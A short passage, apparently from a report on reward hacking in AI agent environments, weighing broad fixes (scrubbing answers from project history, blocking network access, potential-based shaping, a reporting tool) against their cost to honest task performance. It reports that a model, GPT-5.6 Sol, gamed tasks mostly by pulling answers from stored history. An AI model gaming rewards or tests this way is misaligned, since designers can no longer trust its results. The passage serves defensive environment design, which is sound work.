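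Some repairs remove many faults at once. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's hacks used a project's stored history, and clearing the answers from that history prevents any command from finding them there. Blocking the network cuts off all outside sources, including ones the designer doesn't know about. Potential-based shaping prevents an agent from gaining extra reward by repeating a loop, without anyone having to find the loops first. A reporting tool instead gives the agent something else to do when it finds a fault.

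Broad repairs can interfere with legitimate work more than narrow ones do. An agent without network access can't look up legitimate documentation either, and passes on the blocked robot task fell from three in three attempts to one in nine. The designer then has to decide whether the task is now a fair test of skill or lacks something an honest worker would need.
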